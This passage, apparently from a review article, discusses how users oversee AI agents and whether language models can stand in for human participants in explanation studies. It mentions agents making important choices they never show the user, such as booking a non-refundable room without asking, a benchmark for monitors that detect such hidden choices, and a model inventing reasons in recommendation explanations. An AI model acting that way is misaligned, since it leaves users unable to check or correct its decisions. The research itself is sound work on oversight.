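| After | What should it do differently next time? | Ask before it accepts a non-refundable rate |

The other four apply throughout: how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour, how to keep that behaviour consistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account. They can conflict. More detail makes an agent's work easier to verify in principle, but gives the user more to read. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages someone's social media accounts and reports every small change. The user receives dozens of messages and misses the one about a post that the agent has rescheduled to the same time as a sensitive event.

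The researchers suggest that agents should ask permission before actions that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps proceed with the rest. This is sensible, but the agent has to recognise which actions those are. The researchers drew the twelve challenges from their experience of building agents and from earlier literature, not from a study of users, and many of the examples are imagined.

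Later user studies suggest that the "during" stage is harder than it looks. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent closely as it worked in a web browser, but at least seven lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. Seven paused the agent to keep up. Another participant mistook a text description of the web page for the agent's reasoning and then gave a wrong account of what it had done. Showing people more of the log as it happens won't help if they can't tell what kind of information they are looking at.

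Leaving all the checking until the agent has finished also takes time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which began with a study of how 12 people check an agent's work, points out that checking can take longer than doing the task oneself. It also notes that users may need to know more than the agent's actions and stated reasons, including what it looked for and didn't find, which sources it never examined, and which decisions mattered but didn't seem important enough to justify an interruption. A report that listed only what the agent had found would leave out the failed hotel search, for example.

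*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can identify important choices an agent never showed the user, and locate the evidence she would need to check them. Some of these choices go against her instructions, and others fill gaps in them, as when the agent accepted a non-refundable rate because she hadn't mentioned refunds. The agent should have asked her before step 6, because she can't cancel the room free of charge. If she could, it would be enough to include the choice in the final report.

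## Language models in place of human participants

Vineis and colleagues' reports still need testing with ordinary users, which is slow and expensive. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared two types of explanation with 26 people. Each person received $35 for a moderated session of about 45 minutes, for a total of roughly 20 hours and $910 in payments before any analysis. Only 13 people did each of the two tasks.

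The usual alternative to human participants is a computed measure, which may not predict whether an explanation helps anyone. For example, software that explains a rejected loan application often looks for the fewest changes that would reverse the decision. But even a single change may be one the applicant is unwilling to make. Some researchers have therefore tried to simulate the participants. These simulated users replace people in an experiment, unlike the user models that agents use to decide what to explain.

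### Simple algorithms as simulated users

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate algorithm for each type of explanation. Each algorithm received the information a participant would see, together with the right answers, and then answered new questions.

In one task, the algorithm had to predict whether a model's output would rise if one of the inputs increased. With explanations from LIME, which approximates a complex model near a single case with a simple formula, the algorithm got 99.7% right. With two other types of explanation, or none, it got between 60% and 65%. Eighty people then did the task, 20 in each condition. They got 69% right with LIME and between 41% and 49% in the other conditions, so the simulation had correctly identified the most helpful explanation.

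The algorithm's accuracy measures how much usable information an explanation contains. If an algorithm trained on many examples can't find the answer in an explanation, a person probably can't either. But a person won't necessarily find an answer that the algorithm can, because the algorithm might also find it in a complete printout of the greenhouse robot's parameters. Chen, Johnson and colleagues intended their method to help researchers choose which explanations to test with people, not to replace those tests.

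Language models don't need training for each task and can answer questions about preferences. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) used them to repeat one earlier user study of explanations and reproduced most of its conclusions, though the results varied with the model and the set-up.

### Five human studies, repeated with 14 models

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended this to five studies and 14 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Nine were commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and five were open-weight. The researchers tested whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people had, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

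| What the models had to do | Result with people | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a diabetes classifier by editing its training data | Information about both the data and the model helped most, then data alone, then model alone | 0.57 |
| Learn a rule from five examples and apply it to new cases | Counterfactuals helped most, then causal explanations, then none | 0.71 |
| Predict whether someone earns over $50,000, with or without AI advice | Advice with similar examples was best, then no advice, then advice with feature contributions | 0.67 |
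| Rate their willingness to make changes to get a loan | People were less willing to make larger changes | 0.51 |
| Rate how likely they were to see a recommended film | Six types of explanation, from most to least persuasive | 0.76 |

Averaged over the five tasks, agreement was positive for every model, from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. But a model's success on one task did not reliably predict its success on another. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet matched the human order exactly for learning a rule and for using advice, yet both scored −0.5 for improving the classifier.

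The scores are also less impressive than they look. Three of the tasks compare only three conditions, which can be ranked in six orders. One order scores 1 and two score 0.5, so a random ranking would score at least 0.5 half the time. Random rankings would average zero, so the models did better than chance overall. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their results don't amount to 14 independent confirmations.

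The loan task only tests whether models, like people, are less willing to make larger changes, and doesn't rank explanations. The film task has six conditions and is more informative, but it measures what people say they would do.

### The reliance experiment in detail

The task with AI advice came from Chen, Liao and colleagues. One group of participants predicted people's incomes, and the other guessed people's professions from short biographies. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with AI advice that was right for 10 of them. For eight cases, the advice showed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, contributed to the AI's prediction. For the other eight, it came with two similar cases, along with the correct answer and the AI's prediction for each.

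| People's accuracy | No advice | Advice with feature contributions | Advice with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biography | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Kenny and colleagues had to reconstruct the cases because the originals weren't available. They gave each language model five labelled examples, to imitate the practice round, and then 16 cases in each of 26 blocks, or 416 in all. Each model answered every case under all three conditions. The 26 blocks match the number of people in the original study, but they are repeated samples from one model, so they don't reproduce the differences between 26 people.

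In the income task, four of the 14 models reproduced the full human order. Nine scored 0.5, and one scored 0.87 because two of its conditions tied. But the human order is itself uncertain, because second and third place were only half a point apart, with standard errors of about three and four points. Another group of 13 people could easily have reversed them. The correlation gives the same score of 0.5 to a model that swapped these two, which hardly matters, and to one that did better without advice than with similar examples, which contradicts the main finding.

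When shown feature contributions, people did better than they had alone if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. A language model could match the order of the averages without becoming over-reliant in the same way. Because neither study tested advice without an explanation, a difference from the no-advice condition could come from the advice, the explanation or both.

The biography task failed for a different reason. The language models already identified professions very accurately without help. A model that is right 95% of the time could gain at most five percentage points from good advice, compared with 40 for someone who is right 60% of the time. Advice that is wrong in six cases out of 16 might well mislead the model. The results would then be weak evidence about which explanation helps a person who is unsure. Kenny and colleagues therefore treated the income task as their main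 result and put the biography task in an appendix. That was reasonable, but the problem will affect more tasks as models improve.

### When a matching order carries over

A language model doesn't need to score the same as people to rank explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues compare it to a pair of badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. The order is sure to survive if

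|error with A − error with B| < |human score with A − human score with B|

Suppose people score 70% with explanation A and 62% with explanation B. A language model that scores 20 points higher than people with A and 15 points higher with B gets 90% and 77%, so A still ranks above B. If the model scores only 5 points higher with A, it gets 75% and 77%, and B wrongly ranks above A.

Checking this condition for a new explanation requires the human scores that the simulation was meant to replace. Kenny and colleagues found that the models reproduced large human differences more often than small ones (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 overlapping comparisons). But a small, cheap study with people can also detect large differences.

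A high rank correlation can also come mostly from one obvious effect. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with 50 people from an earlier study, who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The opening words expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, and the questions covered five subject areas. The reliance rates of one open model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human rates, largely because both were higher for confident answers. But the model's rates differed from the human rates by 31 percentage points on average. For example, people relied on confident answers about law 83% of the time, compared with 2% for the model. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas were less accurate than assuming there were none. Wang and Hu did not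 test the leading commercial models, which might do better.

Language models may also produce effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. This is a serious problem for research on explanations, where many methods turn out to make no difference.

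### Text that suits models better than people

A language model's writing might be easier for another model to use than for people. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from training models on texts rather than having them use the texts to answer questions. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces improved models' accuracy more than training on the alternatives, although people rated those traces the hardest to understand and the most demanding to read. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports the same pattern.

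Language models and people probably also differ in attention. A model can process a long explanation in full, whereas people often skip explanations when they can, as Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments suggested. A simulated grower won't reproduce this unless it also ignores the text when a real grower would.

When language models and people agree, they may be making the same mistake. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models and 216 people rate explanations that a language model had written for film recommendations. People gave the highest ratings to the version whose prompt contained no information about the viewer's tastes or how the recommender worked, so the model writing it had made up the reasons. The language models ranked this version second of five. The version they rated highest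 came fourth with people, although people's top four were close. Neither group reliably noticed invented content. Even a perfect simulation of human ratings would therefore have given the highest score to an unfaithful explanation.

### The researchers' replies

Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to shortlist explanations, preferably very different ones, and then testing the shortlist in user studies. They warn that relying on models alone could favour explanations that work for models but not for the people affected.

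The models may have seen the original studies in training, so the researchers replaced one study's well-known formula for blood alcohol with an invented rule. They also asked GPT-4o to recall the published ratings from the film study, and its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21). They acknowledge that a model could still be influenced by results it can't recite, but argue that memorised answers would raise accuracy equally in every condition and so wouldn't change how the conditions rank. That argument fails when accuracy has no room to rise, as in the biography task.

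They suggest starting with about 100 samples per model, which recovered 93% of the comparisons that the same model produced with the full data. More samples make a model's ranking more stable, but they don't bring it any closer to the human ranking.

### What a sound validation would need

According to Hullman and colleagues, researchers can simply substitute a model's answers for people's only if two requirements are met. The model must not have trained on the situations they want to study, and its errors must not distort the quantity they want to estimate. Small errors can distort it if they differ between experimental conditions. A model that overrates fluent explanations by a few points would bias any comparison between fluent and plain ones.

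Researchers could avoid relying on the first condition by listing all the situations they care about and testing people on a random sample. In the greenhouse, they might list 200 combinations of a recommendation and an explanation, and test growers on 40 chosen at random. The model's error on those 40 would then be a fair estimate of its error on all 200, even if the model had memorised some of the combinations. The estimate would not extend to a new type of explanation or a different group of users.

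The same human data can also correct the model's answers:

corrected average = model's average on all cases + (people's average − model's average on the shared cases)

If the model is right on 80% of all cases and 78% of the shared ones, while people are right on 62% of the shared ones, the corrected figure is 80 + (62 − 78) = 64%. The correction works even if the model is inaccurate, but it requires some human data for each explanation because the model's error may differ between explanations. It has saved little human data so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision by no more than an extra 1,275 human decisions would have.

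To test whether models can shortlist explanations, researchers could record the models' rankings before running a new human study. The study should include placebic explanations and persuasive but false ones, to see whether the models predict both when an explanation won't help and when it will mislead. It would need enough participants to establish a reliable human ranking, and should count separately how often they accept right and wrong advice. It should also use agents, because all five tasks in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* concerned single predictions, decisions or recommendations. Those tasks don't show whether a language model can predict how well a grower will understand a robot that plans ahead or changes overnight.
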